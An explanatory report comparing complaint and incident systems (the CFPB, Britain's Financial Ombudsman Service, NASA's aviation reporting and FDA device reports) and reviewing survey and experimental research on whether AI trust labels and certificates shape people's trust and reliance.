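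## What complaint and incident records show outside AI

Customers run into problems that assessors did not expect and so did not look for. A record of those problems can help the person harmed get money back (redress), help engineers prevent a repeat, warn other buyers, and deter carelessness. No existing system does all of this well. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has published millions of complaints but does not decide who is right, whereas Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can order a firm to pay. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, and makers of medical devices must report failures to their regulator.

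### One complaint's path through the CFPB

Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis, to protect customers of banks, lenders and other financial firms. Suppose a bank charges a customer $35 for an overdraft, and the customer believes the bank caused it by processing a payment late. Few people would hire a lawyer over $35. The legal scholar Littwin (2016) says the most fundamental reason for an agency to handle complaints is to settle disputes like this, which might otherwise have nowhere to be heard.

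The customer can file online, by phone or by post. Since February 2026, anyone filing online has had to click through three extra pages first, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). The pages tell people to dispute errors in a credit report with the credit reporting agency before they complain. They also appear for unrelated complaints, such as this one about an overdraft, and the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objected to that in *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026).

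The CFPB passes the complaint to the bank, usually within a day. If the bank has less than $10 billion in assets, the complaint goes to another regulator instead. The bank confirms that the person is a customer. It has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it explains that it needs longer, and it picks a code for the outcome. "Closed with monetary relief" means the customer got money. "Closed with non-monetary relief" means the bank fixed something else, such as a wrong record, and "closed with explanation" means the customer got only reasons. The bank can also return a complaint without a full answer if, for example, it suspects fraud.

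The CFPB publishes the complaint once the bank confirms that the person is a customer, or after 15 days, whichever comes first. The entry names the bank and shows the product, the date, the rough location and the type of response. The customer then has 60 days to comment on the bank's response, but the CFPB does not rule on whether the fee was fair.

The bureau received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, according to CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), and firms answered 99.6% of those it sent them on time. What customers got depended heavily on the product:

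| Complaints sent to firms in 2025 | Money | Other relief | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | Under 1% | 37% | 53% |
| Credit reports | 0.02% | 40% | 51% |
| Credit cards | 12% | 19% | 63% |
| Checking and savings accounts | 10% | 5% | 83% |
| Mortgages | 2% | 3% | 91% |
| Money transfers and virtual currency | 2% | 2% | 94% |

The customer with the overdraft therefore has roughly a one in ten chance of getting money back. They will almost certainly get a prompt answer, but it will usually be a refusal with an explanation.

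Firms choose these codes themselves and have applied them differently. In June 2026 the CFPB said that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief. Firms also returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, and one national credit reporting agency accounted for more than 90% of these. Fraudsters may have targeted that agency, but it may also have used the code more freely than its rivals did.

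### What happened when the complaints became public

The CFPB collected mortgage complaints for more than a year before it published them on 28 March 2013. In *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, Dou and Roh (2024) used that date to isolate the effect of publication. A bank with many complaints might have been losing customers anyway because it was a bad bank, so Dou and Roh compared banks across counties.

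In Illinois, for example, Wells Fargo had many complaints in both McHenry and Kendall counties when the database opened, while Bank of America had many in McHenry but few in Kendall. If borrowers respond to published complaints, Bank of America should lose ground to Wells Fargo in McHenry, relative to what happens in Kendall:

effect = (Bank of America's change − Wells Fargo's change in McHenry) − (Bank of America's change − Wells Fargo's change in Kendall).

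National trouble at Bank of America would affect both counties, so it would cancel out in the comparison. A slump in McHenry that hit both banks equally would cancel out too. The comparison could mislead only if something else hit one bank in one county at the same time as publication. As a check, Dou and Roh looked at small business lending, which mortgage complaints should not affect, and found no significant link.

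The study covered 118 large banks and 29 million mortgage applications from 2011 to 2015. Where a bank had one standard deviation more complaints per mortgage, applications fell by 10.5% after publication of the complaints. The fall first appeared in 2014, the year after publication. Total applications to the large banks did not fall more in counties with more complaints, which suggests that borrowers moved between large banks.

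Borrowers seem to have moved toward better banks. Over the next five years, banks with more complaints per mortgage faced more CFPB enforcement actions and paid larger settlements. They also had lower customer satisfaction scores from the testing organisation Consumer Reports. The unverified complaints therefore carried some information about quality, and publishing them brought borrowers' trust closer to what the banks deserved.

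Most borrowers probably never opened the database, but newspapers reported on it, consumer groups used it to advise people, and the comparison site NerdWallet included complaints per loan in its lender ratings. The effect was larger in counties with more high-school graduates and more competition between lenders. White applicants reacted more to severe complaints than minority applicants did, so the people who most needed a warning may not have received it.

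It is less clear whether the banks improved. Complaint numbers tend to fall back after a bad month even if nobody does anything, so Dou and Roh measured how fast they fell. Before publication, a bank with unusually many complaints in a county still had about 44% of the excess a month later. After publication, it had about 37%, and the change came mainly from banks with high complaint numbers. Those banks may have started fixing problems sooner, but they would show the same pattern if they had only become better at talking customers out of complaining.

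The loss of applications also faded in 2016 and 2017. Dou and Roh see this as a sign that banks had dealt with the causes, but borrowers may have stopped paying attention. Dou and Roh also warn that banks may have improved their mortgage service by taking resources away from products outside the database.

Research also found responses in deposits and mortgage lending. Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025), in *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure*, found that banks with published complaints lost uninsured deposits and offered higher interest rates in response. Uninsured deposits are those above the federal insurance limit, so their owners have good reason to watch for signs of trouble. *Are the voices of customers louder when they are seen* found that banks with many complaints on the release date later approved a larger share of mortgage applications than other banks in the same county,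 especially in communities with few financial services. These banks changed their conduct, but approving more loans does not necessarily mean treating borrowers better.

### Who gets money back

In *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, Haendler and Heimer (2025) analysed nearly two million complaints filed since 2014 and found that when a complaint led to a payout, the average was $1,470.

*The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (Haendler and Heimer, 2021) found that complaints from low-income and African American areas were 30% less likely to end in a payment, although these areas filed as many complaints as richer ones. The gap barely existed under the Obama administration and grew substantially under the first Trump administration.

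The CFPB sometimes reviews a firm's answers to complaints and sends the firm a confidential report on their faults. According to *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, these reviews led firms to pay out more, but better-off customers gained most. This is probably because customers who know the rules and argue well get more when the firm itself decides the complaint. So even when anyone can complain, most of the redress can still go to confident people.

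### The complaint system after the cuts

Complaints to the CFPB have grown so fast that it is hard to know what their number measures. The CFPB received about 352,000 in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. It sent almost 5.4 million to firms in the first nine months of 2026, according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026). Most of the growth is in complaints about credit reports. The CFPB blames credit repair companies, which charge people to dispute bad entries on their reports, social media influencers, and AI tools that file on a person's behalf.

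The bureau said in its June statement that it could not rely on the data as a picture of the market. But it also reported that the three national credit reporting agencies closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before. Either many of the complaints were justified, or the agencies found it cheaper to change a record than to contest the complaint.

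Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), tested the CFPB's complaint data and judged it reliable enough to show trends in the number and type of complaints. FedScoop reported that the CFPB declined to answer GAO's questions about how it maintains the data. Both agencies' views can be right, because a database may count complaints accurately even if those counts are a poor measure of how many people firms have harmed.

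On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing customers' descriptions of what happened and its charts of the complaint data. It argued that the descriptions were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that publishing them needlessly harmed companies' reputations. All of this was also true when it began publishing them in 2015. The borrowers in Dou and Roh's study first reacted to the complaint data before any descriptions were public, so the remaining data could still influence where people borrow.

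Investigators lose more without the complaint descriptions. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*, recalls repeatedly using them as a reporter at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, because people's own words often pointed to larger problems in a way that a code such as "closed with explanation" cannot. The older descriptions remain available in an online reading room, but reporters will not have new ones to show them what is going wrong now.

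The bureau also has fewer people to act on complaints. Its staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, and a proposal to cut 67% of the workforce is in the courts. The bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of firms. Since adopting its new priorities, it has started one enforcement case, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past.

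Some former employees think firms have noticed. Complaints more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the money customers received rose by only 12%, to about $105 million, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). This works out at $16 per complaint, down from $29. But complaints about credit reports almost never lead to a payment, so if they made up most of the increase, the average would have fallen even if firms had treated every customer as before.

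News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) avoids part of this problem by counting the people who got relief rather than dollars per complaint. In New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, complaints rose by 29% over a year while the number of consumers who got relief fell by 17%. Extra complaints alone cannot reduce the number of people who get relief. But the CFPB issued new instructions during that period, so firms may also have changed how they use the outcome codes.

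### An ombudsman who can make a firm pay

In Britain, the customer with the disputed overdraft fee could take the bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament created under a law passed in 2000. The bank first gets a chance to settle the complaint, normally within eight weeks. If the customer is still unhappy, an investigator looks at both sides' evidence and suggests an outcome. Either side can reject it and ask an ombudsman for a final decision.

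The ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances", taking account of the law, the regulator's rules and good industry practice. If the customer accepts the decision, it binds the firm. If the customer rejects it, the firm owes nothing under it and the customer can still go to court. An ombudsman could award up to £445,000 for complaints that reached the service from April 2025 and concerned more recent events.

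Customers pay nothing to use the service. Financial firms fund it through an annual levy and a fee for each case, which they pay whether they win or lose. In 2025–26 the fee was £650 per case after a firm's first three. The issuer-pays arrangement that produced lenient pollution audits in Gujarat also relied on fees from the firms being judged, but a British bank cannot choose its ombudsman. The fee gives a bank a strong reason to refund a charge of about $35 before the complaint reaches the ombudsman, perhaps even when the charge was correct.

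The service received just under 200,000 complaints in the year to March 2024 and about 306,000 in the next, when disputes over commission on car loans helped push up the total. It upheld a little over a third of those it resolved. Because it sees only disputes that the firm and customer failed to settle, this figure does not show what share of all complainants had a case, or what share of customers firms treat unfairly. A bank that quickly pays every customer with a good case will have a low uphold rate, because mostly weak cases will reach the ombudsman. A high rate suggests that a firm is turning away customers it should have paid.

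Firms object that "fair and reasonable" is too vague and that the ombudsman can in effect apply new rules to past conduct. In July 2025 the British government proposed to treat a firm that had followed the regulator's rules as having acted fairly. This would make decisions more predictable, but a customer could lose a case because the rules did not yet cover a new kind of product, and independent judgement is most useful in such cases.

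### Do people trust an ombudsman who rules against them?

Most complainants lose, so a complaint service that satisfied only winners would soon have more critics than supporters. Naomi Creutzfeldt, a scholar of informal justice, surveyed people who had recently used ombudsmen in Britain and other European countries. Creutzfeldt and Ben Bradford analysed the British answers in *Dispute Resolution Outside of Courts* (2016).

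Winning made people more positive. But people who thought the process had been fair were also more willing to accept the decision and had more confidence in the ombudsman, even after accounting for the outcome of their complaint. In research on courts and police, a fair process usually means that officials listen, explain themselves, treat people with respect and do not take sides.

The survey cannot show how much a better process would raise trust among people who lose their complaints. People answered after they knew the result, and someone who has just lost £2,000 may remember a polite investigator as biased. People with strong feelings may also have been more likely to reply. Asking people about the process before they learned the decision would be a stronger test.

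Judging a complaint channel by such surveys is also risky, because good manners and clear letters could raise trust in bad decisions as easily as in good ones. To check whether an ombudsman deserves trust, a second ombudsman could decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the first decisions, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

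On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to begin their approach and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

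The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised leniency, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the reports and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA knows a lot about aviation and is neutral, because it has no power to punish pilots.

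A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened and gives their name and phone number. Specialists read the report and may call for more detail. If they see an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart or a broken runway light, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it. They then cut off the strip of the form with the reporter's name and return it to the reporter as proof of filing. The anonymous account can go into a public database, and pilots receive lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter.

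People who file reports also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot filed within 10 days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so people are clearly willing to report under this bargain. The system's effect on safety is much harder to establish. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but engines, navigation equipment, weather forecasts and training have also improved, and there is no similar country without a reporting system to compare against. The best evidence is individual hazards that somebody fixed after an alert.

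Immunity also affects what people report. A pilot has a strong reason to file within 10 days if a controller tells them they strayed from their assigned altitude, but has less to fear and may not file if nobody noticed. An increase in altitude reports could therefore mean that pilots are making more errors or that better radar is catching more of them.

### What device makers must tell the regulator

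The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, relies mainly on legally required reports. A manufacturer has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. If it has to act urgently to prevent a serious risk to the public, the deadline is five working days.

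Hospitals and nursing homes must report suspected device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days, and serious injuries normally only to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA puts reports in a public database called MAUDE, which names the device and its maker and includes reports about AI medical devices. A report is not an admission that the device caused the harm.

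These duties produce more than two million reports a year, but many failures are never reported to the FDA. In 1986, GAO estimated that the agency learned of less than 1% of device problems in hospitals. That figure is out of date, since Congress passed a law in 1990 requiring hospitals to report, but a busy nurse may still replace a faulty pump without reporting it, or assume that the patient's illness caused the problem.

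The power morcellator shows how long a serious harm can go unreported. Surgeons used this device to cut up fibroids, which are growths in the womb, and remove the pieces through small incisions. If a growth contained an undetected cancer, the device could spread it. Morcellators had been on the American market since 1991, but the FDA received its first report of cancer spread this way in December 2013. The agency then estimated that about 1 in 350 women who had surgery for fibroids had such a cancer, so the harm very probably began earlier. The surgeon might never have seen the patient again, and another doctor treating the cancer had no obvious reason to blame the device.

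Some reports reached the FDA but not the public. The agency had allowed certain manufacturers to report well-known problems in summaries, so the individual incidents did not appear in MAUDE, its public database. In 2019 Kaiser Health News, a non-profit news service, found that MAUDE held 84 reports about surgical staplers for 2016, while the summaries covered nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme that year and released the older records.

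### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose that one firm has 1,000 complaints and another has 100. The first looks ten times worse, but it has 10 million users and the second has only 200,000:

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Complaints | 1,000 | 100 |
| Complaints per 10,000 users | 1 | 5 |
| Users harmed, if both firms harm 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Share of harmed users who complained | 10% | 50% |

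The large firm's complaint rate is a fifth of the small firm's, so the ranking reverses once the number of users, the denominator, is included. But the last two rows show that this ranking could be wrong too. Both firms may harm exactly the same share of their users, while the small one makes it easier to complain. The complaint rate is

complaints per user = share of users harmed × share of harmed users who complain,

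and the record shows only the result of the multiplication.

In 2016 the CFPB warned visitors to consider a company's complaint numbers alongside its size or market share, but its complaint database did not include those figures. Dou and Roh had to get the number of mortgages from another source before they could compare banks. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, makes comparison easier by publishing many firms' complaints relative to the size of their business, such as complaints per 1,000 accounts.

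The right denominator for a complaint or incident rate depends on the product. For a pacemaker it might be the number of patients and how long each has had the device, and for an automated vehicle it is usually the distance driven. For an AI chatbot, the number of users could be a poor choice, because one person may ask it a question a month and another may use it all day. Developers hold the usage data and can decide whether to publish it.

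A change over time is easier to interpret than a comparison between firms, but only if reporting habits stay the same. Complaints to the CFPB doubled in a year, but no one suggested that banks' conduct had become twice as bad. Harm can also go unreported. The FDA received no cancer reports about morcellators for 22 years. To estimate how much harm a product does, researchers need a source that doesn't depend on people choosing to report, such as a review of hospital records or a survey of a random sample of users.

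### Why one system cannot do everything

| | Redress | Learning | Public record | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB complaints | Some, but the firm decides | Regulators and researchers can look for patterns | Names firms; no new descriptions since August 2026 | Lost customers; little enforcement since 2025 |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Strong, through binding decisions | Limited, since it decides one case at a time | Names firms in published decisions | Compensation and case fees |
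| Aviation Safety Reporting System | None | Strong, including near misses | Anonymous accounts | Deliberately weak |
| FDA device reports | None directly | Can lead to warnings and recalls | Names devices and makers | Recalls and penalties |

Some of these aims conflict. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA because it removes their names, but a passenger choosing an airline would want to know which airlines had near misses. If NASA ranked airlines by number of reports, the most honest airline would probably come last, and its managers would soon discourage reporting. Device makers face a similar problem, since every report they file adds to a public count against their product.

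The British ombudsman can award redress because it checks people's stories, which takes time and money. Skipping those checks lets the CFPB handle millions of complaints, but it also lets credit repair companies file in bulk at little cost. The ombudsman has had trouble with mass claims too. In April 2025 it began charging claims companies and law firms £250 for each case after their first ten, and it refunds most of the fee if the customer wins. The fee discourages speculative claims but not people who file for themselves, who can still complain for free.

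## Surveys and experiments on labels and certificates for AI

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues asked 302 people in Switzerland an open-ended question about who should award a trust label for AI. The government was named by 49%, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) by 37% and a company by only 5%.

The support for government is surprising given earlier polls. In a survey published in 2019, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans which institutions they trusted to develop AI. They trusted university researchers and the military most, and the government came last, behind technology companies. In 2021 KPMG and the University of Queensland published a survey of 6,054 people in five countries, who also trusted universities most to develop and govern AI, and governments and businesses least.

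*A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2023) describes both polls and notes that neither included a question about certification. Someone who doubts that a ministry could build a good AI system may still want it to inspect one. Both polls also predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what people think now.

Blösser and Weihrauch ran an experiment in Britain, partly because trust in government was low there by European standards. Each of the 404 participants read about one type of certifier that would test AI systems against international rules, then rated their approval of it from 1 to 7. The government scored 4.79, an NGO 4.47, a commercial auditor 4.19, and a company declaring its own compliance 4.17. The government's lead over the last two was statistically significant but small, at about 0.6 points. It came from AI used in health and public safety. For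 AI used in finance and social services, participants had no clear preference.

The more worrying result is that participants approved equally of certification by a commercial auditor and a company's self-declaration, even though only the certification involves an outside check. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that many did not understand the difference. If buyers don't understand it either, a company gains little by paying for an honest audit when it could vouch for itself.

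*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) describes a conjoint experiment in which 203 Germans judged invented certificates that differed in several features at once. Researchers use this method to estimate how much each feature counts. The organisation behind the certificate mattered most to participants, the criteria and the frequency of checks mattered moderately, and self-certification hardly mattered.

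For high-risk uses of AI, the Germans put more trust in a certificate for the application itself than in one for the way the company developed it or managed its AI work. That is sensible, because a company can have orderly procedures and still sell a bad product. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the company's overall management of AI worked best.

People find it easier to say that the certifier matters than to name a suitable one. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* describes interviews with 16 developers, users and other people interested in AI, who looked at prototype labels modelled on the EU's energy label. Half doubted that an issuer would be objective, some feared bribery, and nobody could name an obvious organisation to issue the labels.

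In the Swiss survey, 81% of respondents said they would prefer an AI system with a label and 6% said they would prefer one without, but they didn't have to pay more for the labelled system or give up a better one that had no label. Scharowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that people act much as they say they would in such scenarios. Studies of food labels give reason to doubt this, since the labels' effect in French supermarkets was 17 times smaller than in laboratory studies.

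### Labels on products that do not exist

The Swiss survey also tested a real label, the Digital Trust Label from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation. A digital service earns the label by passing an audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. Participants then read about the label and rated the same two systems again, this time as systems with the label.

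| Average rating, 0–100 | Before the label | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

Even with the label, people trusted AI in high-stakes uses less than they trusted unlabelled AI to recommend a song or a route.

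The survey had no control group. Everyone saw the label between the two ratings, so nobody knows how much the ratings would have risen without it. People who have just read about a trust label and are then asked the same question about trust again can easily guess which answer the researchers expect. The Swiss Digital Initiative also paid 2,500 francs towards the survey, although Scharowski and colleagues say it had no part in the design or analysis.

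In interviews with another 12 people, some wanted to see how often the AI is right, which the label does not show. They worried that without such figures the label could encourage "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said that "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, meant what they had expected. In the survey, 55% said the label addressed their concerns about AI.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with proper comparison groups. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Half of them saw a certification label, which raised their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

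The second experiment, with 232 people, compared no label, a plain label and a detailed one that listed the European Commission expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The plain label raised intentions by 2.2 points and the detailed one by 2.5. Trust was also about half a point higher with the detailed label than with the plain one. Reading the list raised participants' trust even though they could not check whether MyJob met any of the requirements. A firm with a weak certificate could raise trust the same way.

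Most participants in these two experiments were young people living in Germany, whom the researchers recruited through social media and direct messages. The third experiment tested the detailed label again, on 846 people who roughly matched the British population by age, sex and ethnicity. People who saw the label scored only 0.6 points higher on intention to use the system than people who did not. This result deserves the most weight because the sample was much larger and more varied. It still shows a real effect, but one only about a quarter as large as in the second experiment.

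Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in an online study, *In seal we trust?*, that trust seals generally did not change how much people trusted an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that had issued the seal. People most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

The issuer may explain much of the difference. In the third British experiment, participants read that a foundation specialising in AI had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. Anyone who believed this description already accepted that the issuer was competent, whereas a real shopper who sees an unfamiliar logo on a website has no such assurance. This explanation fits the German conjoint study, in which the certifying organisation mattered most.

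But the link between trust in the issuer and trust in the AI system could have another cause. Some people are more trusting than others, and they may trust both whether or not there is a seal. A better test would randomly assign people to issuers with good or bad reputations, as Lins and colleagues did for an invented cloud storage service.

The studies also report different results on stakes, though these are mostly compatible when put on the same scale. The Swiss survey by Scharowski and colleagues found larger effects for high-stakes uses, whereas the British experiment found no difference between uses such as job applications and uses such as music recommendations. In the Swiss survey, the label raised trust by 2.5 points more for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes uses on a 0 to 100 scale, which equals about 0.15 points on a 1 to 7 scale. The British estimates have a margin of error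 of about 0.3 points, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference that small. Swiss participants also started with more trust in the low-stakes uses, which left less room for it to grow.

### What people assume when there is no label

A label can affect products that don't carry it. The 846 people in the British experiment each rated two AI systems, one after the other. Some rated one system that handled job applications and one that handled university applications, and the rest rated one that recommended music and one that recommended television series. The order within each pair was random. Everyone read that the second system had not received a certification label. The only difference was whether the first system had been certified.

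De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had just seen a certified system rated the competence and reliability of a second system at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label. The first group was also less willing to use the second system, by about the same margin. The two groups did not clearly differ in how well-meaning they thought it was.

This is the harm that Creane and colleagues predicted for good sellers who cannot afford a certificate. The loss was only 0.3 points, but a small developer could suffer it without changing its product. The experiment probably overstates the effect, because a seller would hardly advertise that its product has no certificate. On a real website the label would be absent, and many visitors would not notice.

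In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested what people assume about a product when nobody mentions that it has no label. The label looked like a traffic light, with red for low trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and green for high. A hundred people in Germany and Austria each rated 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants, shown with AI-generated pictures and brand logos. The label colours were assigned at random, and some products had no label.

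Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose as the label went from red to yellow to green. People also said they would pay more for a product with a better label. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow label.

Pfeuffer had found the same pattern in a similar experiment with labels for data security and privacy, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026). In that experiment, people rated all the unlabelled products first, so they might have chosen the middle of the scale only because they had no basis for judging them. In the newer experiment, the unlabelled products were mixed in with the others, so people could compare them with products with red and green labels. People may still have chosen the middle of the scale because they knew nothing about a product.

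If real buyers think this way, a voluntary graded label will not work as the theory of disclosure predicts. In that theory, buyers assume the worst about a product whose seller discloses no grade, but Pfeuffer's participants assumed an unlabelled product was average. The maker of a red product would therefore do better without the label, and the maker of a yellow one would gain nothing by paying for it. Only green products would carry the label, and buyers would continue to overrate the red ones. Diners in Los Angeles likewise did not assume the worst about restaurants without a grade card. Pfeuffer concludes that graded labels for AI should be compulsory, and the participants' assumption about unlabelled products is the best argument for this in the experiments.

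Two other findings suggest limits to what a label can do. A red label made people think less of the product but not of its brand, so a company might sell one bad AI product without hurting sales of its others. However, participants saw each brand with its label only once, and repeated bad grades could do more damage. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly also trusted green products more and red products less than other participants did, so a label may be least useful to buyers who know little about AI, even though they need it most.

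### What fictional products leave out

MyJob does not exist, so it has no true error rate, and nobody can say whether people who trusted it more were right to. An experiment like this can show that a label is persuasive, but not whether it leads to calibrated trust.

A small calculation shows what is missing. Suppose a label adds 9 points of trust, as in the high-stakes part of the Swiss survey, and an assessor gives it to 95% of good products and 30% of bad ones. Average trust in good products rises by 8.6 points and average trust in bad ones by 2.7, so the gap between them widens by about 6 points. If the assessor passes 60% of bad products instead, the gap widens by only about 3. In general,

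change in the gap = trust the label adds × (share of good products that get it − share of bad products that get it).

Experiments with fictional products measure only how much trust a label adds. They don't measure whether labelled products deserve more trust than unlabelled ones, which depends on the assessor. In Edelman's test of websites, sites with the TRUSTe seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, so a more persuasive seal would have misled visitors even more.

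De Almeida and colleagues conclude that labels effectively communicate that an AI system is trustworthy. Their experiments support the narrower claim that labels are an effective way to tell people a system is trustworthy, whether or not it is.

To study calibrated trust, researchers need an AI system that people can use and that is sometimes wrong. They can then count how often people accept its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. Two experiments from 2026 did something close to this.

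### A certified system that makes mistakes

Wischnewski's team gave 644 people an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. Some used a reliable version and others an unreliable one, with or without a certificate. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, gives the main results.

Before they used the system, people trusted the certified version more (an average rating of 3.53 compared with 3.19) and planned to watch it a little less closely (3.67 compared with 3.87). These differences are modest, but it is risky for a certificate to make people less watchful before they know whether the system works.

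After people had used the system, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. The certificate still affected trust indirectly, because people expected more from a certified system and were more disappointed when it performed badly, which lowered their trust.

This is mostly good news for certifiers, because a certificate could not conceal a bad product for long, and a company that obtained one for a poor system risked a stronger reaction than if it had none. It also suggests why labels seem so powerful in studies of fictional products. Participants know almost nothing else about the product, while someone who has used a system for an hour has better evidence than a label provides.

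However, the correction works only if people notice the mistakes. Mistakes are hard to notice in credence goods, such as systems that sort job applications, so the extra trust and reduced vigilance could last for years. The experiment provides the least evidence about these products, which certificates are supposed to help with most.

The most unexpected result was that people followed an unreliable system's correct advice more often when the system had a certificate. Users who lose patience with an unreliable system may reject its good suggestions along with the bad ones, and the certificate seems to have made this less likely.

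OwnYourAI presents this as evidence that certificates help people rely on AI appropriately. It would be if people had not also become more likely to follow wrong advice. People who accept more advice of every kind will follow more correct advice without getting better at telling it from wrong advice. Whether the certificate was useful depends on how many wrong answers people accepted along with the right ones, and on how much harm those wrong answers would do. In a medical laboratory, one missed infection could outweigh several correct results.

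### A laboratory market for AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* reports an experiment in which 330 people took part in a small market. Each person was given 30 questions, which asked whether a patch of skin was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned them 10 pence, and they learned the result each time.

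Good systems gave the right answer 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons in the study after Akerlof's paper on used cars, only 15%. A third of the lemons had the same high accuracy score as the good systems, because they had done well in tests but would fail on new cases. The ten systems changed after every question, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group, and participants did not know how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw the accuracy scores, which let them avoid most but not all of the lemons. A final group of 30 people faced nine lemons and saw the accuracy scores and the quality of the data behind each system, which together identified the one good system with certainty.

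The study assumed that people working alone would get about 55% of the answers right. With that figure in mind, the numbers above show when it pays to use the AI:

| Chance that the AI's answer is right | 3 lemons in 10 | 6 lemons in 10 | 9 lemons in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only, choosing at random | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Accuracy scores, choosing a high one | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Full information, choosing the good system | – | – | 90% |

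A typical person without scores should use the AI only when lemons are rare, but one with scores should also use it in the middle group. When nine out of ten systems are lemons, people do better without the AI unless they have full information.

People who saw only names used the AI somewhat less when bad systems ("lemons") were common, but they should have cut back far more. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their guesses hardly improved over 30 questions. They did this poorly even though they learned within seconds whether an answer was correct, which few buyers of real AI products do.

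The accuracy scores changed which AI systems people chose, but not how often they used the AI. Participants with scores picked fewer lemons (low-quality systems), and so got about 1.2 more correct answers out of ten when there were three lemons and 0.8 more when there were six. The scores almost made up for doubling the number of lemons from three to six, even though some lemons had misleadingly good scores.

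With nine lemons, the scores did not clearly help. Three of the four systems with a high score were lemons, so even a careful buyer would usually choose a bad one. The right decision was to use none of the systems, but people kept delegating. The scores showed which systems were better, and people seem to have assumed that the better ones were good enough. Any ranking of AI products could mislead buyers in the same way if the whole market is of poor quality.

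Full information added about three correct answers out of ten compared with names only. But people still gave the AI only 57.7% of the questions, when they could see a system that would be right nine times out of ten. This cost them nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. The researchers suggest that people may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control, or still suspected a hidden flaw in the AI. The experiment did not test these explanations, and only 30 people were in this group.

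The same study found that people relied on AI too much in some conditions and too little in others. A label that only increased trust would have helped people who had full information but hurt those who faced nine lemons with little information. The accuracy scores did more good than such a label could, because they helped people choose better systems without making them more willing to use AI in general.

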